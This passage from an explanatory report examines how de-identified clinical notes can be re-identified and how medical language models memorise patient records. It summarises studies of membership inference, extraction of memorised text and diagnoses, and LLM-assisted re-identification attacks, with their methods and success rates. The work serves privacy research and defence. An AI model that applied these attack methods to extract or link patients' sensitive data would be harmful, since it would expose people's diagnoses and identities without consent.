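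In other ways the experiment understates the risk. BERT is a small model by current standards, and the attack used only the six facts it predicted from each note, discarding most of what the note contained. A real attacker who had narrowed the candidates to 30 would go back to the note and look for the one person who drives a school bus. Jiang and colleagues expect that an AI agent able to search the web and social media would do much better. The risk also varies widely between patients. Someone with a common condition may be practically impossible to find, and the 0.34% average is a poor measure of the risk to someone like Anna Brandt.

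### Can a useful note be anonymous?

Jiang and colleagues see these results as an instance of a general problem. They describe a note as the product of three kinds of information that depend on who the patient is: protected details such as the address, medical facts such as a pregnancy, and apparently harmless facts such as a hobby. De-identification removes the protected details, but the other two kinds still correlate with them. A note about a pregnant patient who loves dressage is probably about an adult woman in a wealthy area, even without her birth date or zip code. Removing the medical facts as well would remove the correlation but leave nothing worth sharing. The legal scholar Paul Ohm wrote in 2009 that data in general "can be either useful or perfectly anonymous but never both."

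The argument is sound, but it shows only that the risk cannot be zero. An AUROC of 58.6 from diagnosis alone means that a diagnosis slightly shifts the odds between Brooklyn and Queens, which still leaves millions of people. Whether a patient can be identified depends on how many facts the note contains and who can look them up.

In *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025) accept that scrubbed notes can contain unique details, such as living on the 14th floor of a public housing block with a broken elevator, or leaving prison on a particular date. Their answer is to control access. In the UK, approved researchers usually work with clinical text inside a secure system that doesn't let them bring in other data sets to match against the notes. Ford and colleagues compare this to a reference library, where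 readers can use the books but not take them home.

One estimate of the remaining risk multiplies the chance that the software misses an identifier, the chance that an attacker recognizes it as real, and the chance that an attacker gets into the system. It puts the first at 1% to 3% for the best tools and the other two near zero, so the product is also close to zero.

The first two estimates look too low. The 1% to 3% applies to a single identifier, and a long note can have more than 50. In the Texas Children's study, every language model left at least one identifier in at least 35% of the notes. The formula also omits the quasi-identifiers that the software correctly leaves in place, which the NYU attack used. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the third factor, access. That may be enough for notes inside a well-run secure system, but it doesn't protect notes that a hospital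 sells or sends to a developer.

### What attackers have recovered

Direct tests of scrubbed notes are rare, partly because researchers need the real identities to check their results. Ford and colleagues cite a review that found just six published attacks on health data, none of them on clinical text. Only one targeted data that met a recognized de-identification standard, and it identified 0.013% of patients, or about 1 in 7,700. The NYU rate was roughly 26 times higher, but the comparison is loose because the two attacks searched different data.

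Ford and colleagues also report that they know of no patient harmed by the release of MIMIC-III, which has been available to researchers for years. They cite a study of the more than 90 million US health records leaked or hacked between 2019 and 2021, which found no resulting case of re-identification or harm. This is only weak reassurance. Sweeney points out that most people don't know these data sets exist, so a patient who lost a job or a loan because of one would be unlikely to trace the cause.

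"Hiding in plain sight" replaces the identifiers found in clinical notes with invented substitutes. *Resilience of clinical text de-identified with "hiding in plain sight"* (Carrell, Malin and colleagues, 2020) reports the main test of this method against human attackers, in which people read such notes and tried to pick out the real identifiers that remained. They failed to detect about 70% of them, according to the summary in *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*.

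Substitutes protect patients better than plain masks, but readers still found about three in ten of the real identifiers left in the notes. At that rate, an attacker could pick out about 250,000 of the roughly 850,000 names that the best-balanced Texas tool would miss in a million notes, though some would belong to staff. Other studies found less risk. Ford and colleagues cite two in which spotting the real identifiers was nearly impossible, even for clinicians reading their own notes. *Use of "Hidden in Plain Sight" de-identification methodology in electronic healthcare data* (Farrow, Wilde and colleagues, 2022) reports minimal risk in Scottish records. The results may differ because of the notes, the substitutes or how hard the readers tried.

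A missed identifier, such as a stray date or a common first name, may not be enough to identify a patient. A more direct test is to give a model a scrubbed document and a set of candidates and see whether it picks the right person. *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) describes how Morris and colleagues did this with redacted Wikipedia articles, using the pages' fact boxes as the candidate list, and later extended the method to medical records. Under the medical version, DIRI, a note counts as de-identified only if the model can no longer match it to the patient. A note that passes can therefore fail later against a better model.

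Charpentier and Lison's own attack tries to restore the masked details. A search program finds documents that may be relevant, and a language model uses them to fill in the blanks one at a time, so that each answer can help with the next. They ran it on 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, where the masked details include names, places and dates.

The attack's success depended most on which documents the attacker could search. With court summaries, legal reports and synthetic articles about the cases, the attack restored at most 14.5% of the masked details exactly. When the search collection included the original judgments, it restored 48.7%. A version of the model that reasons before answering raised the first figure only to 15.3% but the second to 57.2%, and took about 25 times as much computing time.

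Few patients have a legal report written about them, so the figures for general knowledge may be too high for hospital notes. Patients who have been in the news are an exception, as the Washington study showed.

### Measuring the risk before release

Average rates don't help a hospital decide whether to release a particular note. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) proposes running an attack on each document before release and reporting how many candidates remain on the attacker's shortlist.

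Suppose a hospital has set aside 100 scrubbed notes for calibration and knows which patient each one is about. The auditor runs the attack on each note, and the attacker assigns a probability to every patient on a list. The auditor ranks the patients from most to least probable and adds up the probabilities from the top of the ranking down to the true patient. A small total means the attacker was close to the right answer. The auditor then takes the 96th smallest of the 100 totals as the cut-off.

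For a new note, the auditor goes down the attacker's ranking and shortlists each patient whose running total is within the cut-off. The shortlist will contain the true patient for at least 95% of notes, however accurate the attacker is, as long as the new notes resemble the calibration notes and the true patient is in the attacker's ranking. The hospital can then hold back or further redact any note whose shortlist is too short. For comparison, Ontario's privacy regulator uses a risk threshold of 0.09, or about one in eleven.

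Huang and colleagues tested the method on court cases, biographies, blog posts and short descriptions of people, but not on clinical notes. For the court cases, the risk of identification depended on what the attacker already knew. An attacker with only basic facts about each case, such as its metadata, typically could not narrow the list of 1,268 candidates at all. An attacker with keywords from each case typically narrowed it to one, or to four under a stricter release that also masked quasi-identifiers.

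The results also depended on the model. Clues that Llama extracted from Wikipedia biographies reduced the typical shortlist from 264 of 1,000 candidates to 189, but clues from a similar-sized Qwen model did not shorten it.

A hospital's audit is only as reliable as its assumptions about the attacker. A long shortlist shows that the assumed attacker was unsure, but a stronger one might not be. When Huang and colleagues calibrated the audit on an attacker with ten blog posts by each author and then tested it on one with a single post, the shortlist contained the true author only 83.5% of the time instead of 95%. A hospital would have to recalibrate whenever a better model came out, and it cannot recall notes it has already released. The 95% is also an average over all notes, so the guarantee could fail more often for unusual patients.

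### Rewriting rare phrases

Another approach changes the text itself. Even after scrubbing, most long phrases in a document appear nowhere else, so someone who knows one sentence of the original can search for it and find the scrubbed copy. In *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*, Lison and Anderson (2025) index every phrase of up to eight words in the original collection. In their 13,759 court cases, 93% of the eight-word phrases occurred in only one document. Their program flags phrases, and combinations of up to three phrases, that appear in fewer than a set number of documents. A small language model rewords them, and the program repeats the check until none remain or the model can't find a substitute.

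This removed about 99.8% of the unique phrases and combinations. Asking the same model to paraphrase the whole text left 60% of the unique phrases in the court cases intact, because the model had no indication of which ones mattered. Rewriting with differential privacy, which adds random noise to the choice of words, also removed nearly all of the unique phrases at its stronger setting, but the result barely resembled the original.

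The method would probably remove more meaning from clinical notes than from court cases. Most of the rare phrases in the judgments were ordinary wording that was easy to change, and the rewritten judgments scored about 0.96 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning to the originals. In a second test on Wikipedia biographies, many of the rare phrases were names and specific terms, and similarity fell to 0.73. Clinical notes are also full of specific terms. If few patients at a hospital have hereditary angioedema, the program would flag the phrase, and the model might replace it with "a swelling disorder". That protects Anna Brandt but removes the fact most useful to a doctor or a medical model. The rewriting also took about 53 seconds per court case on one graphics processor. At that speed, a million documents of similar length would take about 20 months.

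Rewording doesn't stop an attacker who compares meanings instead of words. Lison and Anderson converted each text into a list of numbers representing its content and looked for the closest original. Even after many rounds of rewriting, the correct original usually ranked first. They had to delete about half the words in the court cases, chosen at random, before the match failed, and by then the text was barely readable.

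This is the strongest evidence for the claim that useful text cannot be fully anonymous, but it applies only to an attacker who already has the complete originals. Few outsiders have them, but hospital staff often do, as does anyone who has stolen the hospital's files, although a thief can simply read the originals.

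## How models memorise patient records

Scrubbing identifiers from clinical notes protects patients from people who read the notes. But a model can memorise parts of the notes it is trained on, and someone who can only query the model can sometimes extract whole sentences from a patient's record.

### Why a model stores text

A model lowers its training penalty, −log *p* for a token it gave probability *p*, mostly by learning general patterns. A model that has learned which drugs doctors prescribe might give "warfarin" a probability of 0.2 after "The patient went home on", for a penalty of 1.6 (in natural logarithms). General patterns don't help it predict Anna Brandt's record number, 4471902. If the model gives each digit a probability of 0.1, the penalty for the seven digits totals 16.1, and the training program can lower that only by making those particular digits more likely after her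 name. It does this a little each time it processes her note.

Predicting each token slightly better is usually not enough to make a model recite a passage. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, calculate the probability that a model generates a passage by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, it will generate a 30-token passage about once in a billion tries. At 0.9 the chance is 4%, and at 0.99 it is 74%.

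Models therefore hold more text than they are likely to output. Cooper and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training data, and on a newer novel by the same author that it could not have seen. They counted a 50-token passage from *The Da Vinci Code* as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any original passage in the newer book. By that test, the 70-billion-parameter version had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 tries.

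### What raises the rate

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that memorization grows log-linearly with model size, the number of copies of a passage in the training data and prompt length. Each doubling of one of these adds roughly the same amount to the share of text that the model reproduces. The effect of model size held up when the researchers repeated the analysis on other models, but the effect of duplicates was less regular, which they attributed to quirks of the training sets.

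Repeating a passage in the training data strengthens a model's memorisation of it, even when the copies aren't identical. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, inserted artificial 100-token passages and altered copies of them into the training data of four small general-purpose models. They measured how reliably they could tell from a model's output probabilities that a passage had been in the data. A copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced had 60% to 65% of the effect of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced had 13% to 19%. Paraphrases had 13% to 34%, with a larger effect when they shared more words with the original. The models seem to memorise wording much more than meaning.

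**Model size.** A larger model has more weights to store details in. Li, Qian and colleagues at Yale (2025) gave two sizes of Meditron the openings of clinical guidelines from its training data (*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*). The version with 7 billion parameters continued 10.5% of them with at least 30 consecutive matching tokens, and the version with 70 billion did so for 21.8%.

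A longer prompt leaves fewer plausible continuations. *Shared Path* (2025), a study of multilingual models, tested prompts of 35, 85 and 135 tokens and, with a few exceptions, found more memorization with longer ones.

Developers often run through a small fine-tuning set several times. Li and colleagues saved a copy of one model after each pass over a set of hospital records. The model's rate of 30-token matches was 7.5% after the seventh pass, when it was best at diagnosing new patients, and 11.6% after the tenth. The exam-question version of another medical model, PMC-LLaMA, had a rate of 18.2% on its training questions, while a version that the Yale team fine-tuned had 3.0%. The team suspects that the original developers trained for too long.

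A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training data but gets worse on new data. Stopping training before that point reduces memorization but does not prevent it. In the Yale records test, the memorization rate had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the training data, when the model was still improving on records outside the training set. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) cites earlier work in which models memorized text without the usual signs of overfitting.

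**Rare strings.** *Learned but Not Expressed* also cites research showing that how easily a string can be extracted depends on how often it occurs and how distinctive it is. A string can be both distinctive and frequent if it is rare in the language but common in the training set. For example, "drives the school bus in Little Ashby" might appear in ten of Anna Brandt's notes and nowhere on the web.

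### Copied notes and templates

Clinicians rarely write a note from scratch. Many copy the patient's previous note and edit what has changed, a practice known as copy-forward. Record software also inserts template text, such as "Negative for chest pain, shortness of breath", which the clinician adjusts as needed.

Much of the text in hospital records appears more than once. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, found that 50.1% of the 33 billion words in 104 million notes duplicated earlier documentation. Clinicians had reused their own text in about half of the duplication and a colleague's in the other half. Searle, Ibrahim and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text*, studied American intensive care records and British hospital notes and found that a note overlapped with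 the one before it by 43% to 65% on average, depending on the measure.

In *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) cite a study of 23,630 hospital progress notes whose writers typed only 18% of the text, copied 46% and took 36% from templates. Their own software removes templates and all but the first instance of copied text, which shortened the charts of 1,000 Stanford patients by 47.3%. Progress notes had the most copied text of the common note types, at 37%, while instructions to patients were mostly template text.

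Copy-forward is a greater privacy risk than templates because it repeats one patient's details within that patient's chart, giving a model many chances to learn them. Suppose Anna Brandt's clinic carries a 100-token paragraph of her history through ten monthly notes and changes about ten tokens each time. If the 65% figure applies, the ten versions have about the same effect on memorisation as seven exact copies (1 + 9 × 0.65 = 6.9). A template repeats the same words across thousands of patients, so the model learns it thoroughly, but reciting it reveals nothing about any of them.

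MIMIC, the set of Boston records that most privacy tests use, may contain less duplicated text than current hospital notes. Cahoon and colleagues' software removed 12% of MIMIC-III as duplicates, compared with 24% to 31% of three sets of Stanford notes. The comparison is rough because Stanford's system logs which notes and templates a clinician drew on, while in MIMIC-III the software could only look for repeated sentences and paragraphs. If the difference is real, a model trained on current hospital notes may memorise more than one trained on MIMIC.

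Copying can also spread mistakes, as Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) discuss in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, so a model may repeat a false statement about a patient as readily as a true one. AI transcription may reduce the duplication. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports less copied-forward text in emergency notes that software drafted from the doctor's conversation with the patient.

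### The 30-token measure

In the usual test of memorization, the tester gives the model the opening of a training document, often 50 tokens, and lets the model continue by choosing its most likely token at each step. The document counts as memorized if the continuation contains a run of at least 30 tokens (roughly 20 words) that also appears in the rest of the document. Some testers require a run of 50. The score is the share of documents that count as memorized, so a score of 15% doesn't mean that the model can recite 15% of the text.

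The threshold is meant to exclude coincidences. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2, a general model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries written later. It correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the training passages, but also for 1.84% of the new ones, which it can't have memorized. About a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore due to predictable text. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data.

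A test that counts only long verbatim matches as memorization misses short disclosures. Anna Brandt's name and diagnosis take perhaps ten tokens, so a model could output both without being counted as memorizing them. The test would also miss a paraphrase, such as a statement that Brandt "relapsed into alcohol use after her marriage ended", which discloses the fact without matching the note. Li and colleagues also scored their models with looser measures of overlap and similarity in meaning, and found up to twice as many possible cases of memorization.

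They also fine-tuned models on medical exam questions, then deleted one answer option from each question and asked the models to supply a new one. In one set, Med-Llama-3 reproduced the deleted option for 15.0% of the questions, compared with 6.5% for the general model Llama 3, but their 30-token scores on the same questions were close, at 4.2% and 3.1%.

Template text inflates memorisation scores. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, continued the pretraining of a general model on 378,035 notes from American family practices, with identifiers left in. They prompted it with the details of a patient's appointment and marked every token that fell within a 30-token match to that patient's notes. Template text made up 36% of the marked tokens overall and about 87.5% of those in the section that lists symptoms by body system. About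 45% of the matching passages also appeared in other patients' notes, and 4.9% appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 patients.

Only the remaining matches matter for privacy. The sections on a patient's current illness and past history consisted mostly of text that was both revealing and specific to the patient. Of all passages with both properties, 37.5% appeared in more than one of the patient's notes. Ronaghi and colleagues conclude that copy-forward probably amplifies memorization. The figure is weak evidence on its own, because so much of a typical chart is copied that many memorized passages would recur even if copying had no effect on memorization. Controlled tests by Shilov and colleagues provide stronger evidence for the same conclusion.

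### The Yale study

Li and colleagues ran the broadest test of memorisation in medical language models, covering continued pretraining, fine-tuning on exam questions and fine-tuning on patient records.

The result on continued pretraining that bears most directly on patients comes from Me-LLaMA, which its developers built by training the general model Llama 2 further on biomedical papers and the MIMIC notes. Given the first 50 tokens of MIMIC-III notes, Me-LLaMA produced a 30-token match for 15.3% of them and a 50-token match for 5.4%. Llama 2 itself scored 0.10% and 0.02%. Other medical models in the study scored under 1% on the published papers in their training data.

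Because MIMIC-III is de-identified, the 15.3% measures how well Me-LLaMA recalls the wording of the notes, not whether it would reveal a name. A passage it reproduces could still contain a rare diagnosis or an unusual family history.

The comparison with Llama 2 probably exaggerates how much Me-LLaMA memorized about individual patients, mainly because Me-LLaMA has learned the hospital's standard phrases and would beat Llama 2 even on Boston notes that neither had seen. Li and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, 7 billion parameters for Llama 2 and 13 billion for Me-LLaMA, but that difference is far too small to explain a 150-fold gap. Testing Me-LLaMA on notes held back from its training, as Cooper and colleagues did with Wikipedia, would show how much of the 15.3% reflects particular records.

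For the test on patient records, the team used 13,000 patients who had come through the emergency department of Yale New Haven Health between 2014 and 2024. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on 10,000 of the records, without removing identifiers, to list a patient's diagnoses from the history and laboratory results. This raised the share of new patients for whom its top diagnosis was correct from 48.6% to 54.8%. It also raised the share of training records with a 30-token match:

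| Prompt length (tokens) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00% | 2.29% |
| 100 | 0.08% | 3.89% |
| 200 | 0.69% | 17.26% |
| 300 | 4.17% | 23.82% |
| 500 | 7.24% | 28.17% |

The match rate can overstate memorization. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 had not trained on these records, yet when given 500 tokens of a record, it matched the rest 7.24% of the time, probably by repeating phrases and results from the prompt. Such repetition could also explain about a quarter of the matches after fine-tuning at that prompt length. With 50 tokens, the model matched nothing before fine-tuning, so the 2.29% match rate afterwards is clearer evidence of memorization, though some of those matches may come from Yale's templates.

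The team then searched 10,000 of the fine-tuned model's outputs for PHI. They ran detection software and checked each item it found against the patient's original record, which left 3,192 confirmed items. Of these, 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names and 79 were locations. Their definition of PHI covers clinicians as well as patients, and their example of a name is the doctor who signed a report, so fewer than 901 were patients' names. They also gave no matching count for the model before fine-tuning, which could have repeated an age from the prompt or guessed one correctly.

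Software for detecting identifiers misses some in a model's output, as it does in notes. Li and colleagues read 200 outputs by hand and found 30 pieces of PHI that the detector had missed, 23 of them the patient's sex. They also found 98 pieces of sensitive information outside the standard definition of PHI, including 19 mentions of substance use or similar histories, 34 details about relatives and 36 about test results or treatment. Most of the details about relatives only recorded who had given the medical history, such as a daughter, so the 98 vary widely in how much harm they could do. The count also can't be scaled up to all 10,000 outputs, because the team chose the 200 from outputs that overlapped with the original records.

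### What survives later training

Developers usually fine-tune a model after continued pretraining, but this may not erase what it has memorised. Li and colleagues compared the 50-token passages that Meditron reproduced before and after fine-tuning on medical questions. When they prompted each version with 500 tokens of clinical guidelines, both versions reproduced 87% of the passages that at least one of them reproduced.

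That percentage slightly understates how much memorised text remained, because it also counts passages that only the fine-tuned version reproduced. After fine-tuning, Meditron still reproduced 93% of the passages it had reproduced before. With shorter prompts, the share ranged from 71% to 83%. The result may not apply to patient records, because guidelines contain a lot of repeated text, which is the hardest kind to remove. Still, it shows that developers can't rely on fine-tuning to remove patient details.

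### Useful and harmful memorization

Li and colleagues divide what medical models memorise into beneficial, uninformative and harmful content. Beneficial content includes drug instructions, diagnostic criteria and facts about genes. Uninformative content includes legal disclaimers, such as a statement that a website is for education only. They read 400 of the passages that Meditron reproduced from clinical guidelines, and 192 were disclaimers of this kind. Harmful content includes a patient's name or the story of a relative's death, reproduced from a hospital record.

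The kinds overlap in practice. A sentence about how a patient with hereditary angioedema responded to a drug is useful medical knowledge if it comes from a guideline, but may expose Anna Brandt if it comes from her chart. For coded records, Tonekaboni and colleagues designed tests to distinguish general medical inference from harmful memorisation, in both a model's output and its internal representations.

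Developers can't simply train a model not to memorise, because it learns the dose of a rarely used drug through the same weight updates as the details of a patient who takes it. Both may appear only a few times in the training data, and a penalty on memorisation doesn't distinguish the private one. Penalising every 30-token match would suppress guideline passages that doctors want the model to get right, and would miss a ten-token name and diagnosis.

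Stopping the Yale training at the second or third pass would have resulted in a model that reproduced less of its training text but diagnosed less accurately. Removing duplicates before training and limiting the influence of each patient's record are more targeted remedies, but they also have drawbacks.

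## What attackers can recover from a trained medical model

A model that has memorized part of a patient's record exposes the patient only if someone can extract that part. Researchers test this by attacking models themselves, and their results depend heavily on what they assume an attacker already knows. Someone who has the first half of a patient's discharge note can extract much more than someone who knows only the patient's age and job, but very few people have the note.

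| Test | What the attacker has | How the attacker uses the model | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the blank | A patient's name | Compares how probable the model finds different diagnoses for that name | The patient's real diagnoses rank high |
| Membership inference | A record, or part of one | Measures how well the model predicts it | Telling training records from other records |
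| Extraction | Facts about a patient, or the opening of a note | Lets the model continue | The output repeats the patient's notes or gives a true diagnosis |
| Linkage | Unnamed images and a separate set of reports | Scores how well each report fits each image | Pairing an image with the right report |

### The 2021 tests on BERT

In 2021, Lehman and colleagues tested whether someone who knows a patient's name could learn the patient's diagnoses from a model. They trained BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words, on the MIMIC-III notes with invented names put back in, and studied the 27,906 patients whose names appeared in their notes. They gave the model sentences stating a named patient's condition, with the condition hidden, and measured the probability the model assigned to each of 6,841 diagnoses.

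A successful attack would rank the 14 or so diagnoses that the patient had above the rest. The model's AUROC was 0.61, while ranking the diagnoses by how common they were, without using the model or the name, scored 0.93. That baseline is hard to beat because a few conditions are so common among hospital patients.

Lehman and colleagues then made the task easier by putting the patient's name in front of every sentence before training, but the AUROC barely changed (0.62). Training a classifier on BERT's internal representations of a name and a diagnosis raised the AUROC to 0.92. The classifier did slightly better (0.93) without the name, because it had learned which diagnoses are common rather than which patients had them. The researchers also tried to distinguish names BERT had seen in training from names it hadn't, and did no better than chance.

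The team also had BERT write 500,000 short passages and picked out the sentences that contained both a patient's name and a condition. The patient really had the condition in 23.5% of these sentences, compared with 12.2% for an ordinary BERT not trained on the notes. This result is harder to interpret because the figure was only 4.2% for the version trained with a name in every sentence, which should have leaked the most.

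These results were reassuring because BERT was then the usual choice for clinical text, and researchers wanted to share the models they had trained. But Lehman and colleagues cautioned that better attacks might succeed, and advised researchers to release only models trained on de-identified notes.

The reassuring 2021 results on BERT don't carry over to the generative models developers train now. BERT is poor at writing running text, whereas a model such as Lang1 can continue a note from its opening. Newer models are also far larger, and other hospitals' notes may name patients more often than those in MIMIC-III. The 2021 attacks were also simple, and a year later other researchers ran a better one on the same BERT models.

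### Membership inference

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether a model was trained on it. The answer can reveal something that isn't in the attacker's copy. Suppose a clinic trains a model on the full charts of its HIV patients. Someone who has only a note about Anna Brandt's sprained ankle, and finds that the model was trained on it, learns that she has HIV.

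Many research collections are selective in this way. *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models* (Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu, 2021) used one hospital collection that included only patients with heart disease or cancer. Ronaghi and colleagues trained their model only on data from patients who had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses, including HIV, abortion and bipolar disorder. Membership in a less selective collection can still reveal where a person was treated.

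The simplest attack uses the model's loss, the penalty for poor predictions that training reduces. Models usually predict text they have trained on slightly better than new text, so the attacker flags a record as training data if its loss falls below a threshold. Jagannatha and colleagues tried this on BERT, the smaller DistilBERT and the generative model GPT-2, all trained on hospital notes. They also tried attacks that use the model's internals, such as how strongly a record would change the weights. They measured success as the share of training records flagged minus the share of other records flagged, so guessing scores zero.

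The most successful attack, which used GPT-2's internals, flagged training records at a rate about 7 percentage points higher than other records (for example, 47% versus 40%). DistilBERT leaked least. GPT-2 leaked more than BERT, probably because BERT's training hides words at random and an attacker can't reproduce which ones were hidden. The attacks worked better when they averaged over all of a patient's records, and patients with rarer combinations of diagnoses were usually more exposed.

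These modest scores partly reflect a weak attack. A model predicts "vital signs stable" well whether or not it trained on the note, and it predicts an unusual sentence badly even if it did. The penalty alone therefore doesn't reliably distinguish text the model trained on from text that is easy to predict. Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, corrected for this with a second model trained on biomedical papers but not on the notes. If the target model assigns a passage a much higher probability than the second model does, the target probably trained on it.

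They ran this attack on the BERT models that Lehman and colleagues built. The AUROC was 0.90, up from 0.66 with the penalty alone. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the notes from outside the training data, the attack caught 79% of the training notes, compared with 16% with the penalty alone. When they combined all of a patient's notes, the AUROC reached 0.99.

About nine in ten of the notes the attack flagged did come from the training data, but so did half of all the notes in the test. If only one in ten of the test notes had, fewer than half of the flags would have been correct. The attack also does not recover a diagnosis from a patient's name, which Lehman and colleagues had tried to do. But it does show that the models had retained much more about particular notes than the 2021 tests detected.

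Jagannatha and colleagues' attacks succeeded on MIMIC-III notes that were already de-identified, although their study wasn't designed to test de-identification. Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024) tested it directly in *De-identification is not always enough*. They trained a classifier on 8,066 de-identified MIMIC-III discharge summaries to assign the 50 most common diagnosis codes. Their attacker has a copy of a patient's note, removes the identifiers in the same way, and runs it through the classifier to get a probability for each code. A second program, trained to recognize the pattern of probabilities that training notes produce, then predicts whether the note was in the training data.

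The attack's AUROC was 0.79, and it flagged training notes 47 percentage points more often than other notes. Training on half as many notes, each cut to 1,500 tokens, lowered the AUROC only to 0.74 and made the classifier worse at assigning codes. Removing identifiers gives little protection here because the attacker can still match the rest of the note.

Sarkar and colleagues also trained the classifier only on artificial notes. They extracted key phrases from 4,033 real notes and had GPT-3.5 write a new note from each set. An attacker with the real notes could still tell which patients' notes had been used as sources, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74, compared with 0.75 when the classifier was trained on the real notes.

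These figures are a poor guide to how well the attack would work on foundation models. A small classifier trained on a few thousand notes tends to overfit more than a language model trained on hundreds of millions of words. The attacking program was also trained on the target classifier's own training notes, which is realistic for an owner testing the worst case but not for an outsider. The experiment also had no comparison with unscrubbed notes. Sarkar and colleagues cite a study by Vakili and Dalianis that made this comparison with BERT-type models and found that membership attacks worked about equally well whether the notes contained the original names or substitutes.

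A more recent membership inference attack on a generative model did little better than chance. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested Llemr, which its developers had fine-tuned on MIMIC-IV to answer questions about a patient's coded history. The attack tried to distinguish 10,000 question-and-answer pairs in the training data from 10,000 outside it, and its AUROC was 0.54. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the outside pairs, it caught 1.5% of the training pairs. Rewording the pairs first, since a real attacker is unlikely to have the exact text, made almost no difference.

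| Study | Target model | Attack | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | BERT, trained on MIMIC-III notes | Penalty alone | 0.66 |
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | The same BERT | Penalty compared with a second model's | 0.90 |
| Sarkar and colleagues | Diagnosis-code classifier, trained on MIMIC-III notes | Pattern of output probabilities | 0.79 |
| Nemecek and colleagues | Llemr, fine-tuned on MIMIC-IV | Penalty alone | 0.54 |

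Llemr may really leak less, but Nemecek and colleagues got 0.54 using the kind of attack that badly understated how much BERT leaks. Their result therefore doesn't show that a stronger attack would fail.

### The family practice study

Ronaghi and colleagues came closest to the situation of a real attacker, who usually has neither a patient's note nor the start of one. They used Qwen3.5-9B, a model with about 9 billion parameters, and 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 patients at 192 small family practices in 44 states. Patients had an average of 14 notes each, and the median patient's records covered nearly four years.

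They then defined six levels of knowledge and had the model write a note about the patient from each. The table shows the AUROC for recovering a diagnosis of abortion, a diagnosis of HIV, and the average over all six sensitive diagnoses, which also included anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder.

| What the attacker knows | Abortion | HIV | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
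| Age, sex, marital status, job, number of children | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| The same, plus name | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| The same, plus name and some of the patient's drugs | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Name, birth date, last visit date, provider, practice | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| The same appointment details, plus the reason for the visit | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| The same, plus the doctor's account of the current illness | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

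At the lower levels, the team removed any drug that would reveal the diagnosis. At the two highest levels, they excluded patients whose reason for visiting or current illness mentioned the diagnosis.

A model can guess a diagnosis from a patient's age and sex without having memorized anything. To distinguish guessing from memorization, Ronaghi and colleagues selected 400 patients for each diagnosis, half from the training data and half from outside it. About half of each group had the diagnosis, and they matched the groups by age, sex and number of notes. If the model did better for patients it had trained on, the difference would come from training on their records.

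With only public facts, the AUROC was close to chance and, on average, the same for patients inside and outside the training data. Adding a name or a list of drugs produced a gap of about 0.02 between the two groups. With the appointment details, the gap averaged 0.22 and reached 0.29 for abortion and 0.32 for HIV.

Given the appointment details, the model also reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's own notes in 95.9% of outputs. These outputs drew on an average of 2.8 different notes, so the details of one visit led the model to reproduce text from others.

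The appointment details are not medical, and many people besides the patient's doctor may have them because they appear on appointment reminders. If Anna Brandt's practice had trained such a model, her former husband, who still gets her mail, or a clerk at the practice's billing company might know enough to ask it about her. They would also need access to the model.

### Testing the result

The 95.9% figure overstates how often the model revealed something about the patient, because a single 30-token match counts and 36% of the memorized tokens were template text. The prompt format may also have widened the jump between the third and fourth levels. From the fourth level up, each prompt followed the layout of a real note, which makes a model more likely to continue with the usual headings and stock phrases, while the lower levels used a plainer format. The format can't explain the gap in diagnoses,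 because the prompts for patients outside the training data had the same layout.

Ronaghi and colleagues calculated the AUROCs only from outputs that clearly stated whether the patient had the diagnosis. For HIV, that was 62 of the 200 training patients in the test. Going by the reported figures, the model attributed HIV to 31 patients and was right every time, so it disclosed the diagnosis for about a third of the 91 patients who had it. If every other output counts as a "no", the AUROC for all 200 patients is 0.67 instead of 0.82. For abortion, the same calculation gives 0.78 instead of 0.91, with 58 correct disclosures among the 101 patients who had one and one false attribution among the other 99.

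A more serious problem is that nearly half of the test patients had HIV, compared with about 1% of the patients in the training data. When a condition is rare, the model can make false disclosures about many more people. It made none about the 109 test patients without HIV, but with so few patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.3%.

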